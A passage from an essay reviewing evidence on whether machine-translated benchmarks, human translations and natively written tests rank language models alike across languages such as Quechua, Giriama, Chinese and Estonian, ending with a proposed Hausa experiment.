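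Human translations already existed in 25 of these languages, so the researchers could compare them with the machine translations. The accuracy of XLM-R, BLOOMZ and Aya-101 differed by only 1.5 to 2.6 points on average, with different parts of the paper giving different figures. Each model also did well in mostly the same languages on both versions, with rank correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. These correlations compare languages within one model, so they don't show whether machine-translated tests would put competing models in the right order.

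The averages are a less reliable guide for languages with little text. On a test of cause and effect with two options per question, XLM-R scored 49% on the human translation into Quechua, no better than guessing, and 59% on the machine translation. A user could conclude that XLM-R understands some Quechua or none, depending on which translation they used. On the story test in Burmese, Aya-101 did better on the human translation, scoring 94% compared with 86% on the machine translation.

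Rajaee and colleagues also found that existing tests may include unusually easy low-resource languages. On the cause-and-effect test, BLOOMZ averaged 63.0% in the low-resource languages that the original test covers and 54.3% in the larger set. If this holds generally, a developer who tests a few low-resource languages will overstate a model's ability in the rest. But part of the drop could come from worse translations, because most of the added languages had no human translation to check against.

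*LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 112 MMLU questions in Latvian and in Giriama, a Kenyan language with about 700,000 speakers. The models averaged 71.3% on machine-translated Latvian and 74.3% after a fluent speaker corrected the text. The difference was not statistically significant and the six models ranked in the same order, so the machine translation was good enough for choosing a model to use in Latvian.

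Machine translation failed for Giriama because the software kept mistaking the language for Swahili, so a native speaker translated the questions instead. The models averaged 47.6%, 27 points lower than in Latvian. Their ranking was almost the same, with only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swapping places, so comparing rankings alone would miss the drop. The study had one Giriama translator, and some of the drop may be due to the translation rather than the models.

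Both Latvian versions were translated from English. One question asks what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492 "according to the children's nursery rhyme". The answer is "blue", because in English it rhymes with "two". Even with a corrected translation, a fluent Latvian or Giriama speaker who had never heard the rhyme would have to guess, while a model could recall it from English.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) raises a similar objection to Icelandic tests. It cites text that software had only half translated and a science question from American schools about low rainfall in Nevada. It argues that scores on such questions may not reflect how well a model reads Icelandic.

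### Agreement with human judgments

Wu and colleagues made the widely cited claim that localised tests correlate better with human judgments (0.68) than translated ones do (0.47). They compared the test scores of 30 models with ratings from Chatbot Arena, the website now called LMArena. The result comes from a single language, Chinese, though the abstract presents it as general. The localised test was CMMLU, a set of questions from Chinese exams, and the translated one was a machine translation of MMLU.

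Better translation made little difference. The human-translated Chinese version of Global MMLU had a correlation of 0.49, so the content of the questions may matter more than the quality of the wording. However, with only 30 models, the 95% interval is roughly 0.43 to 0.84 for the correlation of 0.68, and 0.14 to 0.71 for the correlation of 0.47. A direct test of the difference might be more precise because both correlations use the same models, but the paper doesn't report one.

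Some translated tests matched human ratings better than CMMLU did. In Chinese, the correlation was 0.86 for MGSM, a mathematics test, and 0.82 for ARC, a science test. The round-trip study by Skorobogat and colleagues found almost no relationship for translated mathematics, but it included only six model variants. The data therefore support the claim that Chinese exam questions matched human judgments better than translated American ones, but not a general rule that original tests do so.

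XQuAD, a translated test and the only one in the comparison that required reading a passage, had the weakest match in most languages. Its correlations ranged from 0.11 in Chinese to 0.30 in German. These low correlations are a reason not to treat a reading score as a sign that users will like a model, but they don't show that XQuAD measures reading badly. People who vote on the website judge whole answers, so a model that reads well can still lose votes for dull writing. Writing tasks made up 30% to 45% of the requests that Wu and colleagues examined.

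*Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) compared models' scores on seven original Estonian datasets with people's choices between two models' answers to questions in Estonian. The correlations were moderate to high, depending on the dataset. The study included no translated test, so it shows that original tests can match human judgments but not that they do so better than translated ones. It also cites a Korean result in which an original exam test had a correlation of 0.94 with human rankings, compared with 0.86 for translated MMLU. That points the same way as the Chinese result, although the translated test also agreed closely with the rankings.

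### The missing experiment

Nearly all this evidence comes from knowledge tests in languages with a fair amount of digital text, such as Swedish and Chinese, so it doesn't show whether Belebele would rank models in the same order as an original Hausa reading test, or give them similar scores. There is reason to expect worse agreement in low-resource languages, where translations contain more errors and models rely more on English, but nobody seems to have measured it.

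A direct test would need matched passages. For Hausa, researchers could collect news reports, letters and stories by Hausa speakers, and translate English texts of the same kinds and lengths into Hausa. One group of Hausa speakers would write the questions for both sets, following the same instructions. Models and a separate group of Hausa-speaking adults would then answer them.

The human scores are essential for interpreting a gap between a model's scores on the two tests. Suppose a model gets 80% on the translated passages and 65% on the original ones. If people get 95% on both, the translated test has made the model look closer to a native reader than it is. If people also do 15 points worse on the original passages, those passages may simply be harder. With 500 questions in each set, the margin of error on the difference between a model's two scores would be about 5 points.

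Such a gap could come from unfamiliar subjects or from more natural Hausa. To separate these causes, the researchers could have one translator put the original Hausa passages into English and another translate them back into Hausa, which would change the wording but keep the subjects. Bilingual readers would have to check that the facts were still the same after both translations.

Several studies have parts of this design. MultiLoKo and *Global PIQA*, which includes many low-resource languages, have both local and translated questions, but no passages and no human scores in their main results. Keinan and Tsarfaty compared original and translated Hebrew and concluded that neither can reliably replace the other, but their task was judging pairs of sentences. Moskvina and colleagues tested people and models on the same questions, but had no original set for comparison.

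Thellmann and colleagues could run a partial version in Estonian without writing new questions. Exam-ET includes 484 questions from exams in Estonian as a second language, which Lillepalu and Alumäe describe as mainly gap-filling and reading comprehension. All 29 models have already answered these questions and the Estonian version of Belebele. Comparing how the models rank on each would give a first indication of whether Belebele agrees with an original test of language skill, though Estonian has far more digital text than Hausa or Giriama.
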